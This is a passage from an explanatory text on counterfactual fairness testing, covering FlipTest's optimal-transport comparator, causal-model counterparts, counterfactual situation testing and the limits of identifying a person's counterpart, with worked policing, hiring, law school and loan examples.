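Even a fair model produces some flips, because the generator is imperfect and samples vary. Black and colleagues measured this with a control test on two artificial groups of 10,000 people. Three features had the same distribution in both groups, and three others differed by two standard deviations. The model used only the three matching features, so perfect transport with unlimited data would have produced no flips. To provoke errors, they trained the model on random labels, which gave it a very irregular boundary between predictions of 1 and 0.

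In this test, 167 people flipped from 1 to 0 and 148 from 0 to 1. The published paper describes each number as approximately 3% of the data, but they are 1.7% and 1.5% of the 10,000 people, or about 3% combined. The paper may have meant 3% of the people who could have flipped in each direction, since an appendix shows that the model gave about 5,300 people a 1 and about 4,700 a 0.

These figures give a rough estimate of the noise, but they probably understate it for real uses because, as in the stability test, the correct result was to leave every feature the model used unchanged.

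### A policing model with a planted bias

The main case study uses Chicago's Strategic Subject List, arrest data that the city collected to identify people likely to be involved in violent crime, as victims or perpetrators. Earlier research had found no significant bias in models trained on these data, so Black and colleagues built a biased one. It marks a person as high risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65,

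with both features rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Narcotics arrests are correlated with race in these data, though only weakly (r = 0.12), and are arguably a poorer guide to violence than arrests for violent offences.

The model marked 3,683 of 41,560 Black subjects as high risk. When the generator replaced each Black subject with a White counterpart, 1,290 of these became low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 low-risk Black subjects became high risk. Since high risk is the unfavourable label, the model appears to disadvantage the 1,290. They were disproportionately young and had more narcotics arrests than other Black subjects.

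Flips in this direction make up 35% of the high-risk Black subjects, compared with 3% of the corresponding people in the control test. As shares of the whole group, the figures are much closer, at 3.1% and 1.7%. The imbalance between the two directions is more convincing, because noise in the control test produced similar numbers of flips in both.

Black and colleagues report the same counts in the June 2019 preprint and the final version, but they describe the cost differently. In the preprint they say they used the plain distance in all their experiments, and in the final version they say they squared it. At least one of these descriptions is probably wrong for the policing run.

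According to the preprint's transparency report, people in the positive flipset had 1.32 standard deviations more narcotics arrests than their counterparts, the largest difference for any feature. This correctly identifies the bias, which was planted and so known in advance. But gang affiliation came second, at 0.71, even though the model did not use it, and age came near the bottom, at −0.01, even though it had the largest weight in the model. A transparency report ranks features by how much the pairs differ, whether or not the model uses them. Black and colleagues therefore recommend analyzing the model separately before concluding that a feature caused the result.

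They also built a second biased model, which used age, narcotics arrests and two counts of how often a person had been the victim of a shooting or an assault. It produced 1,968 flips against Black subjects and none the other way.

A further test compared people with the same "true" label. Among Black subjects with a "true" label of low risk, 499 of the 5,002 whom the model had marked as high risk flipped to low, and none flipped from low to high. Among those with a "true" label of high risk, 216 of the 1,568 marked as high risk flipped to low, and 102 of the 3,767 marked as low risk flipped to high. These totals imply that the model marked 6,570 Black subjects as high risk, not 3,683, so the model or the sample must have changed between the tests. The "true" labels came from Chicago's own risk scores and did not record who was later involved in violence, so the test can't show that the model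 made more mistakes about Black people.

### Equal hiring rates and long hair

The hiring case uses artificial data from Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, who wanted to show that a model can equalise hiring rates in an objectionable way. Applicants have two features, work experience and hair length. The model gives experience a weight of 1.2 and hair length a weight of 1.4, and so raises women's hiring rate by rewarding long hair. It hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men.

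These rates look nearly fair, but 1,215 women were hired while their counterparts were not, and 715 were rejected while their counterparts were hired. That makes 1,930 flips, or 19% of the women, compared with 3% in the control test. Pairing the women and men at random would produce about 4,080 flips at these hiring rates, so the observed number is still well below chance.

The advantaged women had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts and slightly less experience. The disadvantaged women had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than their counterparts and slightly longer hair, but they had more experience and shorter hair than the average woman.

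This is the most useful of the case studies, because the hiring rates alone would not have led anyone to examine hair length. It also shows that being in a flipset does not by itself mean a person was discriminated against. The 715 rejected women were paired with hired men who had more experience, a difference an employer can usually defend. Black and colleagues conclude that the model discriminates against some *men*, since the men paired with the 1,215 hired women were rejected largely because of their short hair.

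### Comparison with a causal model

Black and colleagues also compared their generator with the causal model that Kusner and colleagues had built for the law school data. They trained a classifier to predict whether a student's first-year grades would fall in the top half, using LSAT score, undergraduate grades, race and sex, and produced White counterparts for the Black students by both methods. The prediction flipped from the bottom half to the top for 811 Black students with the causal model and 835 with the generator. No predictions flipped the other way with either method, and the researchers describe the results as nearly identical.

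The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier placed no Black student in the top half, so nobody could have flipped the other way. The number of flips therefore equals the number of generated White students in the top half, and two methods could produce the same number while flipping different students. Black and colleagues compare the overall make-up of the two flipsets but do not report how many students appear in both.

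The two methods produced noticeably different counterparts. Among students who flipped, the causal model raised LSAT scores by an average of 1.88 standard deviations and the generator by 1.43. For undergraduate grades, the increases were 0.96 and 0.79. The researchers did not rescale the data for this experiment, so a one-point difference in LSAT score was weighted the same as a one-point difference in grades, even though the LSAT scale is much longer. The generator was therefore penalized heavily for large changes in LSAT score.

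### Comparing equal numbers of arrests or equal ranks

The last experiment compares FlipTest with FairTest, an earlier tool from Florian Tramèr and colleagues. FairTest divides people into subgroups by their features and looks for those in which the model's output correlates strongly with the protected attribute.

Black and colleagues invented two groups of 10,000 people whose only feature was their number of prior arrests, with an average of three in one group and one in the other. The model marked people with no arrests as low risk and people with two or more as high risk, and decided at random for those with one. FairTest found a correlation of 0.25 to 0.29 across the whole population, but weaker correlations in every subgroup it examined. FlipTest found that 2,572 people in the more heavily arrested group flipped from high risk to low risk and none flipped the other way. All 2,572 had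 more arrests than their counterparts.

FairTest worked as designed here. Within a subgroup, it compares people with similar numbers of arrests, and this model treats such people alike whatever their group. FlipTest pairs people by rank, so someone with three arrests in one group may be paired with someone with one arrest in the other. The tools give different results for the same reason that Mike and Vincent give different answers about Clara. Black and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the setting, and that comparing people with similar numbers of arrests makes sense if prior arrests are a strong guide to reoffending. Comparing by rank makes more sense if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct.

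### Checking the generator against the group rates

The proof about flipset sizes also provides a check on the generator. With an exact pairing, the net share of people who flip must equal the gap between the two groups' rates, whichever group the tester starts from. Black and colleagues trained generators in both directions for most of their experiments. The table gives the net shares, assuming the counts cover everyone in each group.

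| Experiment | Gap between group rates | Net flips, original direction | Net flips, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing, all subjects | about 3.9 points | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Hiring | about 3 points | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Law school | not reported | 83% | 61% |
| Arrests | about 28 points | 25.7% | not reported |

The gap for policing uses the preprint's figure of 5% of White subjects marked as high risk, and the gap for arrests follows from the design of the artificial data. Black and colleagues describe the two directions as consistent overall. The directions do agree on which group comes out worse in these cases, but the sizes of the disadvantage are not close. In hiring, the original direction overstates the women's advantage by about 200 people, more than either flipset contains in the control test.

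For the truly high-risk subjects in the policing data, the apparent bias reverses with the direction of the mapping. The original direction gave 216 flips that suggested bias against Black people and 102 that suggested the opposite, while the reverse direction gave 0 and 190, respectively. The researchers blame the small number of White people available for training, about 650, and say they did not expect a good mapping. A tester who had trained only one generator could not have detected this problem from the flip counts.

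### Later versions of the idea

Transport with several features also produces pairings that are hard to explain and usually have no simple formula. Fernandes Machado and colleagues address this with *sequential transport*, which moves one feature at a time, in an order taken from a causal graph. Each step uses the same rank-matching formula as the job example, but among people whose earlier features are similar. In an artificial example, a person with a score of 18.2% had a counterpart with 61.4% under one causal order and 56.3% under the other. Ordinary transport gave 56.5%.

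Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tried three methods on the law school data: sequential transport, ordinary transport and an existing method that uses a causal graph. For a classifier that used race, the average predicted chance of good first-year grades was higher for Black students' White counterparts than for the students themselves, by 0.372, 0.373 and 0.381 respectively. They take this as a sign that the methods give similar results. But any method that reproduces the White students' distribution must give the same average difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores. As with FlipTest's net count, agreement on the average is little evidence that the methods agree on any one student.

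Amazon's cloud business, AWS, adopted the name but changed the method. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* describes a tool that compares each member of the disfavoured group with their nearest neighbours in the other group, as situation testing does. The tool then reports the net number of unfavourable flips divided by the size of the disfavoured group. AWS also reverses the signs, so its F⁺ counts people with an unfavourable result whose neighbours did better.

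One person can be a neighbour to many others in this version, so the net count need not equal the gap in rates. In the job example, only the woman with three years' experience could flip, because men with two and four years are equally close to her, so the net count would be zero or one, not two. The tool is part of SageMaker Clarify, which AWS closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can still use it.

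FlipTest also lacks a formal test of whether its counts could have arisen by chance. In *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021) use transport to test whether a model's disparity on a group fairness measure is a property of the model or a result of randomness in the data. Their test doesn't identify individuals who might have been harmed.

### The limits that the researchers set

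Black and colleagues present FlipTest as a starting point for investigation. They do not claim that it shows a causal link between the protected attribute and the result, and they note that an employer may be able to justify a difference as a business necessity. They also assume that the people who trained the model were not trying to evade the test. The preprint's abstract describes the flipset as people who "were harmed" because of their group, which the final abstract softens to "may be harmed".

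Other warnings appear only in the preprint, including that generative adversarial networks are hard to train and may give inadequate results on data with many categorical features. The law school experiment supports this warning, because the two features that encoded sex matched the real White students' distribution least well of the four recorded features that the researchers checked.

The preprint also restricts the method to finding subgroups that may suffer discrimination, because the generator can introduce noise for individuals. This seriously limits its use for a complainant like Clara, who needs evidence about her own case. If she appears in a flipset, her lawyer should at least check that she still flips when the tester retrains the generator and uses another reasonable cost function. The original code is public and linked from the MaRDI portal's *FlipTest* entry, so a tester with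 access to the model could run that check.

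## Generating a comparator from a causal model

FlipTest turns a woman's record into a man's by reproducing the differences between the two groups, whatever caused them. A tester who uses a causal model instead has to state how the protected attribute affects each of the other features, and can then calculate what one person's record would have been in another group.

The usual tool is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Kusner and colleagues write it as (U, V, F), where V contains the observed variables, U the background factors and F one equation for each observed variable:

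Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ).

Here paᵢ stands for the "parents" of Vᵢ, the variables that directly affect it. A causal graph like the ones Zhang and Wu used shows only which variables affect which, while the equations also specify how and by how much. The background factors cover everything else that makes people differ, such as talent, luck or a good teacher. Once these factors have values, the equations determine the rest of the record. The tester can therefore change one fact about a person and recalculate everything that depends on it.

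### The three steps for one student

Álvarez and Ruggieri fitted a model of this kind, which they took from Kusner and colleagues, to the law school data:

grades = 3.21 − 0.22R + 0.13G + U₁

LSAT = 37.8 − 4.64R − 0.61G + U₂.

R is 1 for non-white students and 0 for white students, and G is 1 for women and 0 for men. The numbers come from ordinary linear regression. Non-white students' LSAT scores average 4.64 points lower than those of white students of the same sex, and the model counts this whole gap as an effect of race.

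Take a non-white man with undergraduate grades of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 43. Under Álvarez and Ruggieri's admission rule he scores 0.6 × 3.7 + 0.4 × 43 = 19.42, which is below the cutoff of 20.8. The tester generates his white counterpart in three steps:

1. *Abduction* infers his background factors. The equations predict grades of 2.99 and an LSAT score of 33.16 for a non-white man. He did better by 0.71 and 9.84, so those are his U₁ and U₂.
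2. *Action* changes the protected attribute, here by setting R to 0.
3. *Prediction* recalculates his record with the same background factors. His grades become 3.21 + 0.71 = 3.92, and his LSAT score becomes 37.8 + 9.84 = 47.64.

The rule rejects the student but would admit the counterpart, who scores 21.41. This is evidence of discrimination, which is indirect because the rule never uses race.

The equations and the rule are linear, so every non-white student's score rises by the same amount, 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64 = 1.99 points. The test therefore flags every rejected non-white student who scored above 18.81, and nobody else. The LSAT accounts for 93% of the increase.

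The adjustment for sex is small. A woman's male counterpart has an LSAT score 0.61 points higher than hers but grades 0.13 lower, so the total rises by only 0.17. Her claim succeeds only if she missed the cutoff by less than 0.17.

The equations also do not cap LSAT scores at 48, the top of the scale. If the student had an LSAT score of 46, his counterpart would have 50.64. With the same grades as before, the counterpart would score 22.6 under a rule that gives a perfect record 21.6. Every non-white student with an LSAT score above 43.36 has a counterpart above 48, so the problem affects the strongest candidates, for whom a selective school's decision is most likely to be close.

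### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned this comparison into a requirement for predictive models. A model satisfies *counterfactual fairness* if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a, and for every other value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means that the protected attribute is set to a′ and everything downstream of it is recalculated. Both sides refer to the same person, and we infer U from that person's actual record. For the student above, the probability of admission is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the rule fails.

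The definition uses probabilities because a record doesn't always reveal the background factors exactly. Kusner and colleagues also built a law school model with one hidden factor, "knowledge", that affects undergraduate grades, LSAT scores and first-year law school grades. Many levels of knowledge are compatible with one student's results, so the computer draws a sample of them, and each produces a slightly different counterpart. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that the method needs a causal model of people's features but not an equation for the outcome that the software predicts.

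Removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race overcharges them, while one that uses both race and car colour can account for a red car being weaker evidence of aggression in that group. In a linear version of the example, the second insurer's prices are counterfactually fair.

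A decision is certain to pass if it uses only facts that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Kusner and colleagues found no such facts in the law school data, because they believed that race and sex affected every recorded score. They therefore predicted first-year grades from the estimated background factors. The typical error was 0.929 when they used knowledge and 0.918 when they used residuals like U₁ and U₂, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. They also checked two ordinary models, one with race and sex as inputs and one without. Changing students' race shifted both models' predictions, though less in the model without race, while changing their sex made little difference. These checks assumed that the knowledge model was true, so they show how the method behaves if its causal assumptions hold but don't test those assumptions.

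Counterfactual fairness can conflict directly with an all-else-equal comparison. Suppose the university in Clara's case credited her with the six papers she didn't write because of motherhood, and granted tenure to anyone with an adjusted total of 15. Clara would get tenure with 12 papers, but Mike, who also has 12, would not. The policy is counterfactually fair, because Clara would have had 18 papers as a man and got the same result. But Mike can complain that the university treated him worse because of his sex. Kusner and colleagues make the same point algebraically. Two people in different groups with the same features usually have different background factors, so a decision that depends only on background factors will treat them differently.

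### Surrounding the counterpart with real people

A generated counterpart gives only one comparison. Álvarez and Ruggieri introduced *counterfactual situation testing* in 2023 to provide more. It works like ordinary situation testing, except that in the other group the tester looks for the k people who most resemble the generated counterpart instead of the complainant. For the student with a 3.7 and a 43, the tester compares the non-white students closest to 3.7 and 43 with the white students closest to 3.92 and 47.64.

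The reasoning is that people in the complainant's own group faced the same obstacles and people in the other group did not, so only the other group's records need adjustment.

The method works even when a committee made the decisions, because the decisions about the real neighbours are on record. Using real neighbours also keeps the comparison within the range of actual data. For example, the white students closest to an impossible LSAT score of 50.64 have scores of 48 or less, although they may not be very close to it.

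Two cases from a 2025 paper by Álvarez and Ruggieri show what the neighbours add. Álvarez and Ruggieri invented 5,000 loan applicants and a lending rule. They tested each woman with k = 15, this time including her and her generated male counterpart in their respective groups. The rule rejected applicant 150 and accepted her counterpart, so she was a victim of discrimination according to counterfactual fairness. But it also rejected all 15 of the men in the dataset most like the counterpart. The groups' rejection rates differed by only 6 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. For applicant 44, the rule rejected all 16 people in the women's group and accepted all 16 in the men's.

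The interval for applicant 44 runs from 1.00 to 1.00, which would mean complete certainty from 32 people. This is a flaw in the formula, which gives a zero-width interval whenever both rates are 0 or 1. Álvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples, and a tester taking a case like hers to court should use one.

### What the method found in the law school data

Álvarez and Ruggieri's rule admits 0.94% of the non-white students and 2.58% of the white students. The table shows how many people each method flagged when the groups exclude the complainants and their generated counterparts.

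| k | Race: counterfactual | Race: ordinary | Ratio | Sex: counterfactual | Sex: ordinary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 256 | 33 | 7.8 | 78 | 77 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 296 | 40 | 7.4 | 106 | 117 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 337 | 61 | 5.5 | 253 | 229 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 400 | 64 | 6.3 | 296 | 258 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 605 | 108 | 5.6 | 605 | 492 | 1.2 |

For race, the counterfactual version flags at least five times as many people at every group size. At k = 50 it flags 337 people compared with 61, which is 5.5 times as many, although *Mutatis Mutandis* describes the difference as almost a tripling.

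For sex, the two methods give similar numbers, as expected with an adjustment of only 0.17 points. The counterfactual version doesn't always find more cases of sex discrimination, although the 2025 paper's abstract says it finds more cases overall. It finds fewer at k = 25 and, if only statistically significant cases count, also at k = 15 (43 against 57) and k = 250 (341 against 366).

### Women who are not white

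A complainant may belong to more than one protected group. Álvarez and Ruggieri distinguish *multiple discrimination*, in which a non-white woman suffers discrimination both as a woman and as a non-white person, from *intersectional discrimination*, which she suffers specifically as a non-white woman. They say EU law recognises only multiple discrimination.

To test for multiple discrimination, they ran the method once for race and once for sex and counted the women whom both tests flagged. Because there were two tests, they halved the usual 5% significance threshold for each. To test for intersectional discrimination, they merged race and sex into one attribute, "non-white woman or not", re-estimated the equations and ran a single test.

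At k = 50, 20 of the roughly 1,830 non-white women met the definition of multiple discrimination, and 11 of those cases were statistically significant. The intersectional test flagged 148 women, all with statistical significance. Álvarez and Ruggieri had expected the opposite, and they present the result as the first evidence for legal scholars' concern that a law against multiple discrimination misses intersectional cases.

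The evidence is weaker than it appears, because a woman counts as a victim of multiple discrimination only if the sex test also flags her, and that test rarely flags anyone in these data. Among the women whom only the intersectional test flagged at k = 15, the average rejection rates in the sex test were 96% for the women's group and 94% for the men's. In the race test, the corresponding rates were 93% and 23%. Most of these women could apparently have brought an ordinary claim of race discrimination. Álvarez and Ruggieri note that lawyers often advise complainants to rely on the dominant attribute in this way.

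The intersectional test is also close to a race test. It compares non-white women with everyone else, about 92% of whom are white. Stronger evidence of intersectional discrimination would be a disadvantage that non-white women suffer but non-white men and white women do not.

### Why more cases don't mean greater accuracy

A higher count of flagged people doesn't by itself validate a method, because the method may be finding more victims or making more mistakes. Álvarez and Ruggieri nonetheless take the higher counts on their loan data as validation of the counterfactual method.

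In the law school example, the number of people flagged depends on the estimated effect of race. If the true effect on the LSAT were half as large, 2.32 points, the student's counterpart would score 20.48 and also fail. A larger estimate would flag more people without any change in how the school treats anyone. The estimate is also open to challenge because it comes from enrolled students. Law schools select on LSAT scores, so the gap among their students may differ from the gap among applicants.

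The invented loan data offer a better test, because the equations that generated them are known. The rule grants a loan if salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. Being female lowers salary by an average of $15,000 and lowers the account balance both directly and through the lower salary. Counterfactual situation testing flagged 288 of the 1,712 women at k = 15, and ordinary situation testing flagged 55.

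Even the 55 are hard to interpret. The rule gives the same answer to any man and woman with the same salary and balance, so ordinary situation testing can find differences only because its matches are imperfect. Such errors should fall in both directions, and in an appendix Álvarez and Ruggieri report that the same method found 45 women whom the rule *favoured*. Of these, 41 were statistically significant, so the confidence intervals did not protect against this error. At k = 100 the method found more women favoured than disadvantaged, 118 against 107.

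The counterfactual version found no favoured women at any group size. Álvarez and Ruggieri consider this natural, since they had built a disadvantage for women into the data. But that also settled the direction of the result in advance, because every generated man is richer than the woman he was based on and the rule rewards wealth, so the comparison can hardly come out in women's favour. They concede that testing for indirect discrimination in this way "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". They reply that the result is only prima facie evidence, and that it at least shows that salary and balance aren't neutral criteria.

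Some of the extra cases are also odd because the women flagged as victims got their loans. Álvarez and Ruggieri emphasise that their method finds discrimination even where a model is counterfactually fair. In the loan data at k = 15, the version that includes the generated counterparts flagged 44 women whom the counterfactual fairness test had cleared. The reported averages show that the rule accepted everyone in the men's groups for these cases, including the generated men. If it had rejected any of the 44 women, the counterfactual fairness test would have flagged her, so all 44 must have got their loans. The method flagged them because the rule rejected some of the women near them, which may be worth knowing when assessing the rule.

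The adjustment doesn't guarantee that the counterpart would be approved either. The paper opens with the example of a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048. Her generated counterpart has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852, which gives him a score of about $120,000, so the bank would reject him too.

Álvarez and Ruggieri treat the causal model, including its equations, as something for the parties to agree on. A domain expert draws the graph and a modelling expert turns it into equations. The result is a shared view of the problem, which need not be the only correct one. This is sensible for a company auditing itself, but a bank being sued has good reason not to agree to equations that add $15,000 to the complainant's salary.

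### Neural networks in place of written equations

A straight line describes many real effects poorly, as the LSAT score of 50.64 shows. A neural network can learn more complicated relationships from data, and could serve as the model g that turned Clara's 12 papers into 18. Álvarez and Ruggieri require the model's output, X̃ = g(X, A), to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. They suggest several kinds of network that could do this, but they use the linear equations in their own experiments and leave the networks to future work.

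A *variational autoencoder* consists of two networks. The encoder converts a record x into a short list of numbers, z, which plays the role of the background factors. The decoder rebuilds the record from z and the protected attribute a. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises differences between q, the encoder's distribution for z, and p(z), a fixed distribution that is the same for every group. To generate a counterpart, the tester encodes a person with their real attribute and decodes with the other one. This works only if z captures what would have stayed the same had the person belonged to the other group. If z still contains traces of race, the counterpart may keep part of the disadvantage that the tester meant to remove.

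Some designs add a further penalty to make the distribution of z similar in both groups. Kusner and colleagues discuss one of them, the variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, and conclude that the penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. The LSAT equation shows why independence is not enough. Suppose the background factor U₂ is symmetric around zero. A model that reverses its sign for non-white students fits both groups' scores exactly as well as the original, and U₂ is still independent of race. But under this model, the white counterpart of the non-white man who scored 43 scores 27.96 instead of 47.64. The data can't rule out this model, so rejecting it requires an assumption about how background factors work.

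A causal version of FlipTest's *generative adversarial network* can use a separate generator for each feature, which takes that feature's causes and some random noise as input. The model learns to turn noise into records that are realistic as a group, but abduction requires finding the noise that corresponds to one real person. The designer has to add another network to estimate that noise. Even if the generated group is realistic, individual people may have the wrong counterparts.

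A *normalizing flow* avoids this difficulty because it is a chain of reversible functions. Álvarez and Ruggieri point to the causal normalizing flows of Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, which can generate counterfactuals without anyone writing out the equations. The flow processes features in causal order and converts each one, given its causes, into a background factor. Training selects the functions that make the observed records most probable. For abduction, the tester runs the functions from features to background factors. The tester then changes the attribute and runs the functions in reverse to get the counterpart.

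The tester must still supply the causal order and assume that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables. The usual design also assumes that each feature always increases with a single background factor, which rules out the counterpart with 27.96. With one continuous feature, a perfectly trained flow of this kind pairs people by rank, as optimal transport does. The causal assumptions then affect what the tester can conclude from the pairing, but not the pairing itself.

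Testing whether a generator produces the right counterparts requires invented data in which each person's true counterpart is known. The loan data nearly meet this requirement, and they show a problem that arises even when counterparts are computed from written equations. According to the published formulas, men's salaries are always multiples of $10,000, and each woman loses $1,500 times a random whole number that averages 10. A woman who earns $35,000 has almost certainly lost $15,000, so as a man she would have earned $50,000. Álvarez and Ruggieri generated a counterpart with $50,796, which suggests that they added an estimated average loss to her salary rather than her own loss.

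The answer is close in her case because her loss was average. But the losses have a standard deviation of about $4,700. If the method adds the same amount to everyone, a woman who lost only $6,000 gets a counterpart whose salary is almost $10,000 too high. A more flexible network would not solve this with real salaries, which don't come in convenient multiples. It could learn how men's and women's salaries are distributed, but it could not infer from a woman's salary alone how much she had lost because of her sex.

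## What data alone cannot settle about a counterpart

The reversed LSAT model in the previous section fitted the data as well as the original. A smaller example shows how such a reversal can determine the outcome of a complaint.

Suppose three women and three men take a test for a job, and the employer hires anyone who scores at least 65. The women score 50, 60 and 70, and the men score 60, 70 and 80. Two different equations reproduce these scores exactly:

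score = 60 + 10M + U

score = 60 + 10M + (1 − 2M)U.

M is 1 for men and 0 for women. U is a background factor that takes the values −10, 0 and 10 equally often in each group. U affects everyone's score in the same way in the first equation, but in the second, a value that raises a woman's score lowers a man's by the same amount.

| Woman's score and result | Counterpart under the first equation | Counterpart under the second equation |
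|---|---|---|
| 50, rejected | 60, rejected | 80, hired |
| 60, rejected | 70, hired | 70, hired |
| 70, hired | 80, hired | 60, rejected |

The woman who scored 50 has no claim under the first equation and a good claim under the second. Records of a million more applicants with the same pattern of scores would fit both equations equally well. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) uses a similar pair, Y = U and Y = sgn(X)U, where sgn(X) is the sign of X, to show that identical data can come from different models.

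The second equation seems unrealistic for a written test, but similar reversals are plausible elsewhere. If managers reward assertiveness in men and penalise it in women, the woman with the lowest appraisal score might have received the highest if she had been a man.

Experiments don't settle the matter either. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial that assigns doses of a drug at random. Alice takes a dose of 4 and gets a health score of 5, well below that dose's average of 7.8. The average for a dose of 6 is 9.7. Alice would have scored 6.9 on the higher dose if patients keep their rank from one dose to another, and 12.6 if the ranks reverse. A third model, in which a patient's results at the two doses are only partly correlated, gives her a range of scores centred on about 8.0. All three models fit everything the trial could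 measure. De Lara calls the choice between them arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and notes that anyone who writes equations that simply add a background factor, as in the law school model, has already chosen to preserve ranks.

### Counterparts as couplings

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, describe causal models and optimal transport in the same terms. Both produce a *coupling*, a joint distribution that gives the probability of each pair of records, one from each group. They set three conditions for a coupling that comes from transport:

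1. The women in the pairs have the same distribution as the real women, and the men the same distribution as the real men.
2. A person whose group doesn't change is their own counterpart.
3. The pairs are the same whichever group the tester starts from.

A coupling matches people in one group with counterparts in another, and it may give a person one counterpart or several with different probabilities. Many couplings fit the same data. One of them pairs people at random, which De Lara and colleagues reject because it makes a person's counterpart unrelated to them. Optimal transport selects the coupling with the smallest average difference between paired people, by a chosen measure, while in a causal model the equations determine the coupling.

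Their main theorem says when the two select the same coupling, if the cost of a pair is the squared straight-line distance between the two records. It makes five assumptions:

- The causal graph has no loops.
- No recorded feature affects the protected attribute, and the attribute is independent of the background factors behind the features.
- A person's group and record determine their background factors exactly.
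- The features are continuous and have finite variance.
- The causal model's map from a record to its counterpart is the gradient of a convex function.

The last assumption extends the idea of an increasing function to several features. With one feature, it means that a higher value never maps to a lower one, which excludes the reversed equation in the job example. The second assumption ensures that the women's causal counterparts have the same distribution as the real men. Mathematicians had already proved that only one gradient of a convex function can turn one such distribution into another, and that this gradient is the optimal transport map. The last assumption makes the causal map a gradient of this kind, so it must be the optimal transport map.

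The clearest case is a linear model with additive background factors,

X = BX + wS + b + U.

S is the protected attribute, w its direct effect on each feature, B the effects of the features on one another, and b a constant. Solving for X gives the counterpart of a person with features x:

T(x) = x + (I − B)⁻¹w(s′ − s),

where I is the identity matrix. The added term doesn't depend on x, so everyone moves by the same amount, as every non-white student did in Álvarez and Ruggieri's version of the law school model. A tester who knew that the true model had this form could skip the equations and subtract one group's averages from the other's.

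The second assumption may not hold in the law school data, although De Lara and colleagues consider it almost always satisfied in fairness problems. Selection on LSAT scores can create a link between race and background factors among enrolled students, even if there was none among applicants.

The last assumption also rules out a common form of discrimination. Suppose women and men have equal experience, but men earn an extra €1,000 for each year of it. The causal counterpart of a woman with ten years' experience is a man with the same experience who earns €10,000 more. In this map, a woman's experience affects her counterpart's pay, but her pay doesn't affect her counterpart's experience. The map therefore can't be the gradient of a function, since the two effects would have to be equal. Optimal transport produces a different map, which will usually change some women's experience as well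 as their pay. De Lara and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the attribute's effect on one feature depends on the square of another.

They also apply optimal transport to the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. Bob is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. A woman with the same measurements would be very unusual. Their map instead gives Bob a female counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. She is a plausible person, but the data can't show that Bob would have had her height and weight if he had been a woman.

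Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) prove in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* that such data can leave any record possible as the counterpart. This holds when a record has two or more continuous features, every combination of values is possible, and the tester has no further information. For each candidate record, some smooth and reversible model fits the data perfectly and produces that record as the counterpart. Under those conditions, Bob's counterpart could equally be a woman of 160 cm and 75 kg.

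### Using extra information to reject a pairing

Further information can rule out some possibilities. Suppose the employer's records include a childhood test that reflects the same background factor as the job test, and does so equally well in girls and boys, but has no effect of its own on the result. If the girl and the boy who did best on it became the woman who scored 70 and the man who scored 80, the reversed pairing must be wrong, because it pairs her with the man who scored 60.

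Braun and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical test. The tester uses the proposed model to convert each record into background factors, then checks whether people with the same childhood score have the same distribution of background factors in both groups. A clear difference refutes the model. Otherwise, the model remains possible, as does every other model that passes. Only one map remains possible if the extra variable has enough values (at least one more than the number of features) and the background factors differ enough across those values.

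They tried the test on a randomised HIV trial that compared the drug zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus didanosine. The outcomes were counts of two types of immune cell after 20 weeks. The test decisively rejected a perverse pairing that reversed patients' positions, but it couldn't distinguish optimal transport from a method that moves one feature at a time, which is the choice testers usually face.

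Discrimination testers would also struggle to find a suitable extra variable. A childhood test score, for instance, may already reflect how teachers treated girls. If it does, a girl and a boy with the same score don't have the same background factors on average.

Transport has another problem when there are more than two groups. As Braun and colleagues note, mapping people from group A to B and then from B to C can give a different result from mapping them directly from A to C. A Black applicant's Asian counterpart could therefore depend on whether the tester mapped the applicant to a White counterpart first.

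### Moving one feature at a time

The *sequential transport* of Fernandes Machado and colleagues uses a causal graph to choose among the possible pairings. If the graph has an arrow from feature X₁ to feature X₂, the method takes two steps:

x₁* = Q(F(x₁))

x₂* = Q(F(x₂ | x₁) | x₁*).

F gives a person's rank in their own group, and Q gives the value at that rank in the other group. The second step uses only people whose first feature is close to x₁ in the person's own group or close to x₁* in the other. Each step is easy to explain to the person, for example as "you ranked 30th out of 100 among students with your grades".

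Sequential transport builds on Fairadapt, a method introduced in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) and designed to adjust data so that any classifier trained on it would meet a fairness criterion. Both methods preserve ranks along a causal graph. Fairadapt estimates the ranks with random forests, which average many decision trees, while sequential transport estimates distributions by giving more weight to people with similar earlier features. Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that no experiment can verify the underlying counterfactual model, but they show that some group-level guarantees hold even if it is wrong.

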